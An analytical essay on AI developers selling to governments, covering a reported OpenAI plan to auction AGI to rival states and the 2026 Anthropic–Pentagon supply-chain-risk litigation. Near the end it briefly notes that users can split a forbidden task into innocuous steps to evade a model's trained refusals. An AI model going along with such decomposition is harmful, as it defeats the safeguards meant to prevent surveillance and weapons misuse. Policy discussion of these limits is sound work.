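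OpenAI calls this account "ridiculous". PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* quotes the company as saying that, at most, people "batted around" high-level ideas for encouraging cooperation between nations. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a radio interview with the two reporters, Marantz recalls another defence, that executives had talked about giving the technology to these governments, not selling it to them. If they meant that, the plan was nearly the opposite of the one Hedley describes, because sharing AI freely might ease a rivalry that a bidding war would make worse.

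Hedley's version is better supported. The New Yorker says it reviewed documents from the time, and several people involved agree that executives grew more excited about the idea as they discussed it. Clark has a reason to make OpenAI look bad, since he now runs policy at Anthropic, its competitor, but the documents were written before Anthropic existed.

Before The New Yorker published the story, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that OpenAI's leaders had once planned to fund and sell AGI by starting a bidding war between the American, Chinese and Russian governments. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) Aschenbrenner had heard this from several people but hadn't seen the memo, and he said he hadn't learned it during his time at the company. His sources may have been the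 same people who later spoke to Farrow and Marantz, so his account adds little independent support.

If the reporting is right, the staff stopped the plan. A young non-profit depends on a few researchers who can easily find work elsewhere, so a threat to leave is serious. Google's employees had similar success opposing Project Maven a year later. By 2026 their influence had shrunk, and Google signed its classified agreement even though more than 600 of them had asked it not to.

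### How a seller profits from rivalry

Clark's phrase comes from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by making a certain choice, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither made it.

Suppose a single developer offers its most advanced AI to two rival states at a price of 1. If only one state pays, it gains an advantage worth 3 and its rival loses 3. If both pay, they have the same AI and neither gains an advantage. The table shows each state's result after subtracting any price it paid. The numbers are illustrative.

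| | State B pays | State B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **State A pays** | A: −1, B: −1 | A: +2, B: −3 |
| **State A does not pay** | A: −3, B: +2 | A: 0, B: 0 |

State A must decide whether to pay without knowing what State B will do. If B pays, A loses 1 by paying and 3 by refusing. If B refuses, A gains 2 by paying and nothing by refusing. A should therefore pay in both cases, and the same is true of B. When both pay, each state ends at −1 and the developer collects 2. If both had refused, each state would have stayed at 0.

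The developer could charge much more than that. Each state will pay anything less than 3 to avoid being the one left behind, so the developer can collect nearly 6 in total. Both states end up paying for protection from each other, and neither gains an advantage.

Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, worked out the most a seller in this position could earn. They assume one seller with a single object, and buyers who each value owning it and are harmed if a rival gets it. The seller asks every buyer to pay and warns that if one refuses, the object will go to the rival it fears most. Buyers can't protect themselves by staying away from the auction, because the result will affect them anyway. Each will therefore pay up to the harm it fears, even if it never gets the object.

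If a sale would harm the buyer's rival enough, the seller earns most by selling to nobody. Suppose two states each value the object at 3 and would each lose 5 if the other had it. If the seller sells to one of them, it can charge 8, made up of 3 for the object and 5 for keeping it from the rival. The rival pays nothing, because the sale it would have paid to prevent has happened. If the seller keeps the object, it can charge each state 5 for not selling to the other, and collect 10.

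The economists had in mind Ukraine, which was left with 176 intercontinental missiles after the Soviet Union broke up. The US and Russia didn't need the missiles but badly wanted nobody else to get them. In 1994 Ukraine got $350 million in American economic aid, another $350 million towards dismantling the weapons and $200 million more from President Clinton, while Russia was thought to have cancelled around $900 million of debt. By analogy, one government might pay an AI developer not to supply another, perhaps with favourable treatment instead of cash.

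Jehiel and his colleagues also found that an auction can lead to a sale even when everyone taken together would have been better off without one. This can happen in the more realistic version of their model, where the seller doesn't know how much harm each buyer would do to the others. Bids don't reveal this, because a buyer's bid depends on what the object is worth to that buyer, and others suffer the harm. A reckless state and a careful one that value the object equally will bid the same. A developer that sold to the highest bidder would have no protection against such a sale unless it also investigated its customers.

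### Why the plan would be harder now

The assumption that states are rivals has held up best. American officials regularly justify military AI by pointing to China, and so do the companies that sell it.

The assumption of a single seller has not held up. The Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with eight companies in May 2026, and that Emil Michael told CNBC the Pentagon wanted a wider range of suppliers after its dispute with Anthropic. If a second developer in the example offered an equally good model for 0.1, no state would pay the first one 1. Both states might still buy out of fear of each other, but competition would keep the price close to the cost of supplying the model. That could change if one developer got far ahead of the rest, as some hope to.

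The plan also fails if the buyers make a deal with each other. In the table, both states would be better off if they promised not to pay, but each could then gain 2 by secretly breaking the promise. Jehiel and colleagues find that such pacts fail unless the buyers can pay one another to keep them. They thought some understanding between Washington and Moscow over Ukraine was likely, but found it harder to imagine the US paying Middle Eastern states not to buy nuclear material. Each side of an AI agreement would also struggle to check what the other had bought for its secret networks.

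The seller must also be able to carry out its threat. Ukraine was a sovereign state and could at least have tried to sell its missiles. OpenAI is an American company, subject to export controls and to a government that can punish it in other ways. If it told Washington that it would otherwise sell to Moscow, officials would be more likely to take legal action than to raise their bid. The economists' model doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that buyers can't coerce the seller.

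But a developer can use a government's fear of a rival without offering the rival anything. Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, summarises The New Yorker's report that from 2017 Altman repeatedly told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. When officials asked how he knew, he replied, "I've heard things." One official who investigated the claim concluded it was only a sales pitch.

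This approach avoids most of the obstacles to the countries plan. It is legal, it needs only one buyer, and it works for any number of sellers, because they can all warn about the same rival. Amodei and Google's executives also argue that democracies must stay ahead in AI, and they may well be right. A seller can both believe in a threat and profit from it, which is a reason for governments to get their estimates of Chinese AI from people who aren't selling to them.

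### How much governments pay

The known military contracts are small for companies of this size. Each developer's 2025 award has a ceiling of $200 million, or $100 million a year if spread evenly over two years. Press reports in August 2026 put OpenAI's run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at about $40 billion, so the contract would bring in about 0.25% of its revenue. TRT World's *Pentagon awards $200M AI contracts to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk’s xAI* also mentions a $200 million contract that OpenAI had received a month earlier. If that money was separate, the share would be about 0.5%. The true figure could be lower, because the Pentagon has not promised to spend up to the ceiling.

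The agreements of May 2026 may be worth more. The Pentagon didn't tell the Los Angeles Times how much it was paying each company, and an official said some of the companies did not yet have formal contracts. Still, to account for a tenth of that run rate, the Pentagon would have to pay OpenAI $4 billion a year, which is 40 times the yearly average of the 2025 ceiling.

Civilian agencies may become bigger customers than the Pentagon. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) describes significant growth in federal AI contracts. Anthropic's October 2026 discount for governments also gives a rough idea of how much it expects to sell them. The company estimates that a 40% discount could save the US government $1 billion (Business Today, 2026). To save that much, agencies would have to use $2.5 billion worth of Claude at full price, for which they would pay $1.5 billion.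 Anthropic was promoting its own offer, and Business Today doesn't say what period the estimate covers. But if the estimate is even half right, civilian sales would be worth several times the Pentagon's ceiling.

These sums make it hard to believe that a developer would give the Pentagon whatever it wanted just for the contract, but a developer may have more at stake than that. Anthropic claims that its exclusion by the Pentagon put much more revenue at risk than the Pentagon was paying. Developers also need investors as well as customers. Marantz told WNYC Studios that OpenAI had just raised $122 billion and, as far as he could tell, was still losing money. A company in that position has to persuade investors that it will keep growing, and a military contract may help with that even if it brings in little revenue.

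### What developers gain besides revenue

In August 2025, the US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT at $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). Within days, it announced a similar offer from Anthropic covering all three branches of government (GSA, 2025). The companies set their prices this low to get government staff used to their products, not to earn revenue.

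The developers started charging real prices when these offers ran out. According to GSA, OpenAI's new agreement took effect in October 2026 and gives agencies a 50% discount for 27 months, with no minimum order. Like Anthropic's, it also covers state, local and tribal governments. Laura Stanton, a GSA official, said agencies had wanted to try AI before committing to a long-term purchase, and that paying by use was the logical next step.

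GSA says its AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion and widened access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. The developers gave up less than that, because agencies that got ChatGPT for a dollar would have bought far less of it at the normal price. The developers' main cost was running the models. In return, millions of people learned to use their products at work, and some of them will help decide what their agencies buy next.

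This is an ordinary way to sell software, and it can be good for the taxpayer. It becomes a problem if an agency builds so much of its work around one model that it can't switch, since the developer could then raise its price or dictate terms. The new agreements reduce that danger by requiring no minimum spend, and GSA has invited other developers to make offers. Retraining staff and rebuilding tools can still be expensive, even if an agency's contract lets it leave at any time.

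Governments can also help a developer without buying anything. They can approve power stations and data centres faster, write lighter rules or let the company sell abroad. If better treatment raised the revenue of a company that makes $40 billion a year by 1%, it would be worth $400 million a year, four times the most that the Pentagon's contract could pay per year on average.

Altman's dealings with two administrations suggest that he understands this. According to Marantz, Altman often visited the Biden White House and encouraged officials to regulate AI more strictly. On the first day of the Trump administration, Marantz says, huge new data-centre projects were announced, and the administration went on to support rapid expansion. Farrow describes Altman's changes of position as part of a wider shift in which safety fell out of favour in both Silicon Valley and Washington.

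None of this is evidence that a developer has handed over a dangerous capability in return for a political favour. Such an exchange would be difficult to prove, because it could happen without any agreement. A company that depends on an administration for permits and power lines already knows what would please officials, so they don't have to ask for it.

### Foreign governments and Gulf money

OpenAI now raises money by offering AI to states, though on very different terms from the 2017 plan. In May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, which helps governments build domestic data centres and provides a version of ChatGPT suited to local needs. In return, these countries are supposed to invest in Stargate, the data centre network that OpenAI and its partners are building. OpenAI said it would coordinate the programme with the US government and presented it as a way to spread "democratic"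 AI.

One country's membership doesn't shut out its neighbour, which can also join or buy subscriptions. In terms of the numbers above, a state that stays out loses much less than 3, so OpenAI can't charge it much for avoiding that loss. OpenAI also can't just take the best offer, because Washington is involved.

The word "democratic" is harder to defend, since the first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy without competitive national elections. Marantz says the data centre OpenAI is building there will cover seven times the area of Central Park and use about as much electricity as Miami. In November 2025 xAI also announced a large data centre in Saudi Arabia with Humain, a company owned by the Saudi state's investment fund. Farrow points out that raising money in the Middle East has become standard in Silicon Valley, though he heard more grumbling about the scale of Altman's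 plans than about anyone else's.

Aschenbrenner argued against this on security grounds in his interview with Patel, saying that a host government could more easily steal a model's weights from a data centre on its own territory, or just seize the computers. If a quarter of the world's relevant computing power were in the Gulf and its rulers took it, everyone else would have only three times as much, which he doesn't consider a comfortable lead. Even if they took nothing, being able to take the weights or computers would give them what he calls "implicit leverage" over the companies and the US.

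Aschenbrenner also considered the usual reply that if American companies turn the Gulf states away, those states will fund China instead. He saw some merit in this and would offer them the benefits of AI, including older models, but he wanted only democracies to host the most advanced systems. He also argued that American companies didn't need Gulf money, since a firm like Microsoft could borrow hundreds of billions of dollars at home. He distrusted the argument about China partly because it reminded him of the countries plan, in which the seller also tells each government what will happen if it doesn't take part.

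His worst cases assume AI far more powerful than anything available in 2024, and a host government willing to wreck its relations with Washington. Leverage short of seizure is more plausible, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has worried about it. In July 2025 WIRED published a memo in which he told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators, and wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He estimated that the Gulf had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought that without some of it Anthropic would find it much harder to keep up with its competitors.

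Amodei distinguished between taking money and building data centres. He still opposed putting large training clusters in the Gulf, because he thought authoritarian governments could use them to gain military power or leverage over democracies. He thought an investor with a small stake and no say in the company would get only a financial return, but recognised that one who might fund the next round has some soft power over a company that needs the money. He proposed seeing how much Anthropic could raise without making other commitments, and refusing if investors asked for any. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in Anthropic's funding round that September.

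The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on Anthropic being able to say no later, when it may need the money more. Competition makes refusing difficult. Under the countries plan, several states would have competed to pay one developer, whereas in the Gulf several developers compete for the money of a few states, and each can justify taking it on the grounds that its rivals will if it does not. This puts the governments in a position to hold an auction, and they could ask for data centres or early access instead of a higher return.

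### Chinese developers and their military

China's government is less like a bidder to Chinese developers, because Chinese law requires companies to support the state's intelligence work. A company that refused would have much less chance than Anthropic of defending its refusal in court or in the press. Offering a military advantage to a rival of Beijing would also be extremely risky for the company.

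Less is known about what Chinese developers supply. The Intercept obtained American contracts by suing for them, whereas the evidence about China comes mostly from procurement notices, patents and the claims of American officials. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the armed forces and related organisations. Reuters could not verify those records, and the official worked for a government that was trying to limit DeepSeek's access to American chips. Later that year Reuters reported that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology.

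Even accurate records of this kind wouldn't necessarily mean that DeepSeek had sold anything to the army. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so a contractor can build one into a vehicle without asking the company. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool from an early version of Llama, a model whose weights the American company Meta had released. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said the researchers had no permission.

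The official also claimed that DeepSeek had provided services to military research institutes, which would be real cooperation. If that is true, DeepSeek has done roughly what OpenAI, Google and xAI do openly for the Pentagon. Someone who objects only to DeepSeek's customer is making a fair judgement about the Chinese government, but that doesn't show that Chinese developers are greedier than American ones.

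## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms on 26 February 2026. The next day President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and from every business that sells to the armed forces. Turning down a Pentagon contract should cost a large developer little, since the known contracts are small compared with its other revenue, but the attempted cutoff also threatened sales to other customers.

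### How the talks broke down

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). From March 2025 they also had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. The usage policy for the Pentagon's work was looser than the public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits didn't worry the Pentagon at first. Its security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance.

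The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the Pentagon and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Hegseth's strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 called for models free of usage-policy constraints, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". This made the demand on one supplier a rule for all of them. After that, his negotiators could hardly give Anthropic an exception without departing from department policy.

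Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic exchanged emails and draft clauses from early December until 4 March. Lin found the correspondence respectful. Amodei wrote that the limits reflected what Anthropic knew about how its models fail, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Michael later declared that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin describes this as an offer to permit exceptions, but Michael took it as a demand for a role in approving military operations and used it against the company in March.

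Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended, and the government has not disputed her account. She says Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, with anyone affiliated with the Pentagon or with any other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

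These threats imply contradictory views of Anthropic. A government would use the Defense Production Act to get a product it considered essential, and a designation to stop using one it considered too dangerous. Lin later took the contradiction as a sign that officials did not really fear sabotage. The threats make more sense as bargaining, because Anthropic would lose either its customers or control of its product if it refused.

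Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help them. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic. He also said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Read literally, his order would have cut Anthropic off even from cloud companies that host Claude and also work for the Pentagon.

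The legal paperwork came afterwards. On 2 March Michael wrote a four-page memo describing the risk, and on 3 March Hegseth signed the formal determination. On the morning of 4 March, Michael read Amodei's latest draft of the contract and emailed him, "I think we are very close here." The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

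### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Congress passed the first, section 3252 of title 10, because it worried in 2010 that a global technology industry left military networks open to attack. That statute lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those the military uses for intelligence or to command its forces. The second, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The two statutes define the term similarly, but with two important differences.

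| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who may pose the risk** | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| **What they may do** | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| **Court** | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| **Result** | Set aside, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

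Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. It asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review the one under section 4713, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It sued in San Francisco over the other designation and the two social media orders. The judges in Washington were therefore reviewing a narrower measure than Lin was.

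### The ruling in California

Lin suspended the section 3252 designation and both social media orders on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. By then the government had dropped the argument, made in Michael's memo, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic had replied that a deployed model doesn't change, that the company can't reach it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The government offered no evidence against this and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

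Lin answered that many software suppliers could do the same if they wanted to. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so Anthropic differed only in having lost the Pentagon's trust. She held that losing that trust didn't make the company an adversary under section 3252. Congress had aimed the law at covert attacks on military systems, whereas Anthropic had argued openly for restrictions in a contract.

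Hegseth had also skipped safeguards that the law requires. He had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, but his letters to six committees contained no such discussion. The Pentagon's own rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael assessed it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

Lin's most serious finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. In his post, Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", and in his memo, Michael listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had increased. The government replied that it would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused its terms and said nothing publicly.

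Hegseth's ultimatum gives that reply some support. On Heck's account, he threatened to designate Anthropic if it refused his terms, and he set no condition about what it said in public. Michael's memo also lists the company's insistence on its terms before it mentions the press. A private refusal might well have been enough for the Pentagon to remove Anthropic from its networks. But a refusal is a much weaker explanation for why Trump banned Claude at agencies that have nothing to do with defence, or why Hegseth ordered every military contractor to boycott the company. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised the boycott, and they didn't defend it. The Pentagon probably dropped Anthropic because the company refused its terms, but the public quarrel explains much of the further punishment.

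Lin wrote that the Pentagon could choose whichever supplier it liked, and she didn't order it to keep buying Claude. She objected to what it did beyond choosing a supplier, but she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was less receptive to Anthropic, and on 8 April it declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon gets AI during a war. At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao dwelt on how unpredictable AI models are, and Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's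 decision a spectacular overreach.

Katsas wrote the majority opinion of 25 September, which the National Law Review summarises for government contractors. Section 4713 covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" the design or operation of a product. Katsas held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. Anthropic argued that the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", show that Congress meant only hostile acts. He disagreed, because people can manipulate something without meaning harm, and he read the law as covering what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever its reasons. He accepted that Lin could reasonably find no bad motive in Anthropic's conduct, and said section 3252 was the narrower law.

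This reasoning makes sense, because a commander whose system refuses an order during an attack is in the same danger whether its designer intended sabotage or acted on conscience. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down and causing an operation to fail.

It is less certain how likely that is with Claude. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority relied on past refusals and on Anthropic's theoretical ability to send updates. The firm adds that Anthropic had resolved the refusals. Lin describes one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov. That is useful evidence that trained refusals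 can interfere with a government's work, but it is weak evidence about the models the Pentagon had tested and approved for its own networks.

Katsas also accepted that Hegseth had no less intrusive option. Anthropic said he could have ended its contract without labeling it a threat to national security. Katsas thought ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have damaged Anthropic's reputation just as much. He accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of having the Pentagon slowly review each system that used Claude.

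#### Where the courts really conflict

The two rulings on the meaning of "supply chain risk" can both be right, because the statutes use different words. The rulings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Katsas found that the Pentagon removed Anthropic over a contract dispute. He pointed out that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that officials kept negotiating after Amodei published essays calling for limits. Lin thought the continued talks showed that officials were happy to make a deal in private while they punished the company in public.

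The courts disagree partly because they were judging different actions. Lin had to explain a government-wide ban and a boycott as well as a designation, and the social media posts that announced them are full of insults. Katsas had to explain only why the Pentagon stopped using one supplier, and a failed negotiation explains that quite well. But Lin found that the section 3252 designation was itself retaliation, and Hegseth can hardly have had a different motive for the one Katsas upheld, since he signed both on the same day.

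They also disagreed about whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first. Lin relied on the D.C. Circuit's own August decision about a company the government had labelled a Chinese military company. The court said officials must normally give notice and disclose their unclassified evidence before attaching such a label, unless they can show a particular need for urgency. Katsas thought it was enough to hear Anthropic afterwards, because the Pentagon legitimately needed to act quickly. That need is hard to see in Michael's email of 4 March, or in Hegseth's decision to keep using Claude for up to six more months.

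#### The dissent

Henderson thought the majority had read "otherwise manipulate" so broadly that the rest of the definition no longer mattered. Lawyers often use the specific terms in a list to interpret a general term at the end. Since "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", she would have limited it to deliberate subversion or deception. She warned that under the majority's reading the government could designate any contractor that enforces contractual limits the government dislikes, even if those limits are lawful and applied in good faith.

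The lawyers writing in the National Law Review share her worry and give examples that don't involve AI. They argue that, on the majority's reading, a software company could count as a supply chain risk because it can suspend customers who haven't paid, and so could "deny" the government access to its product. A company that sends out updates could also count, because it could "manipulate" the product. Suspending accounts and sending updates are both standard in commercial software.

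AI developers are even more exposed, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. If that training is manipulation, OpenAI, Google and xAI also meet the definition, and they are protected only because the secretary does not want to designate them. The majority could reply that he must still find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough. Those conditions do apply, but the court accepted a "clean break" in this case without requiring him to examine how each system used Claude, so a later secretary would probably not find them hard to meet.

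The ruling may also push developers towards weaker limits. Katsas classed refusals trained into the model as manipulation, but they are the main limit that still works on a classified network. A cautious company might prefer to write its restrictions into the contract instead of training them into the model.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), which quotes the petition, the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when nobody has shown hostility or a bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic told the court the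 decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon requests.

Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a think tank aligned with Trump urged the full court not to rehear the case, citing Anthropic's statements about the threats that frontier models pose. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026). This claim is surprising, because the reading of the law at issue could cover ordinary software updates. But full courts rehear few cases, and the government had good reason to make this one look routine.

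Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing. He notes that the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but Henderson's dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling make a rehearing more likely than usual. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November, so the section 4713 designation remained in force.

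Michael repeated on CNBC that day that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays the interview, quotes him complaining that the company's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. But Lin recorded as undisputed that Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions and held out on only two.

### What each side could do to the other

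Hegseth did the most damage to Anthropic through its other customers. The company told Lin that if all the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon. It expected its 2026 revenue to fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of $2 billion would be ten times the most it could have earned from its two-year Pentagon contract. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them. One partner that had been paying it millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

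After the September ruling, Reuters reported Anthropic's own estimate that the designation had already cost it billions of dollars in lost business. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, notes that no court has awarded the company that sum. Anthropic also had a reason to make the losses look large, because it needed to show the courts that it had suffered serious harm.

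Katsas was sceptical, noting that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the Pentagon excluded it. On 19 November the company listed its shares on the Nasdaq at $83 each. They closed that day at $97.17 but had fallen below $88 by the next morning. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, complained that Michael had picked a bad day to criticise the company on television, but there is no evidence that the interview caused the fall.

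The higher valuation suggests that Anthropic could bear the exclusion, but it does not disprove the claim, since a fast-growing company can lose billions in sales and still gain value. Lin attributed Anthropic's growth to her injunction, which had restored the position it held before February. The injunction can only partly explain the growth, because it never covered the section 4713 designation. It stopped the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott about four weeks after Trump and Hegseth announced them. Those measures were the most likely to cripple the company, and the government's lawyers admitted that the boycott had no legal basis.

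The designation that remains in force affects more than the Pentagon's own purchases. A federal contracting rule forbids contractors from using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". According to the National Law Review, it is unclear whether that covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude, or a program used across a whole company, including by staff on a government project. Some contractors may remove Claude entirely to be safe, so the Pentagon can reduce Anthropic's private business without giving orders to anyone outside its contracts.

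#### The Pentagon's dependence on Claude

The Pentagon also depended on Anthropic. Claude was still the main AI tool of Central Command, which directs US forces in the Middle East, when the US struck Iran in March, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review. Officers used it through Palantir's Maven platform to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. The article says the military kept using Claude to process targets despite Trump's ban because classified systems relied on it too heavily to remove it.

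Replacing Claude took months. The chief information officer's 180-day period ended at the start of September. Vincent reported Michael's estimate that most of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by that month. When asked in November whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all, Michael told CNBC that it did not use Claude for "war activities" or for anything Anthropic refuses to do, which did not rule out other uses.

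The Pentagon was using Claude in a war, but its dependence gave Anthropic very little leverage. Anthropic had no way to switch Claude off on the Pentagon's networks and had promised continued access during the transition, and Trump had threatened to prosecute it if it didn't help. The dependence did give Anthropic time. Michael's email of 4 March suggests that the Pentagon still wanted a deal the day after Hegseth designated the company, and the Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately, even though OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the February orders.

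Anthropic's better bargaining position came from a model it had not yet supplied to the government. In April it announced Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software flaws. Within weeks senior White House officials were discussing Mythos with Amodei, and agencies including the National Security Agency were reportedly starting to use it. Michael himself called it "a separate national security moment". A government can eventually replace a model it already uses, but officials have a reason to keep talking to a company they have just banned if its new model has no equal.

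The Pentagon's methods also affected companies outside the dispute. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment without warning, and 38 people who work on AI at major companies said such treatment would discourage open debate about AI's risks. Anthropic could afford to fight in two courts because most of its revenue came from elsewhere, and it got an injunction within a month. A smaller supplier that relied on defence contractors for most of its sales might have failed before a judge heard its case, so it would have had a strong reason to sign by the deadline of five o'clock on the Friday.

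## Can a developer's limits on use be enforced after the sale?

OpenAI reached its classified agreement with the Pentagon within hours of President Trump's order against Anthropic. OpenAI said it had kept the two limits Anthropic had insisted on, against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. The Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for requesting the first two, but OpenAI's published contract language suggests that the two companies meant different things by similar words, at least in the first version of the deal. Even a well-written limit is useful only if somebody can tell when the customer breaks it and do something about it.

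### Where a limit can sit

A developer can write a limit into its contract with the customer or into its general usage policy. It can also train the model to refuse certain requests, or use filters and staff to detect them.

A contract still binds the government on a classified network, but the developer can act on a breach only if it finds out about it. OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. OpenAI would then lose the revenue, and the Pentagon would still have other suppliers. Americans whom an agency had wrongly put under surveillance aren't parties to the contract and would probably never hear of the breach. In George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar there, says "regulation by contract" may be a poor way to govern surveillance and autonomous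 weapons.

A usage policy is weaker still, because it binds only customers who have agreed to it. OpenAI's policy banned military use in 2023, but several of its employees have said that the Pentagon was using its models at the time. TechRadar explains that the Pentagon got them through Microsoft, which licensed OpenAI's technology and offered it on its Azure cloud under different policies. A developer that accepts an "any lawful use" term loses the policy's protection in direct sales too.

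Trained refusals still work on a classified network, but the model can base a refusal only on the user's request. An analyst who asks a model to group map coordinates by time and distance might be planning fuel deliveries or following a person, and the two requests can look the same. Users can also split a forbidden task into steps that each look harmless.

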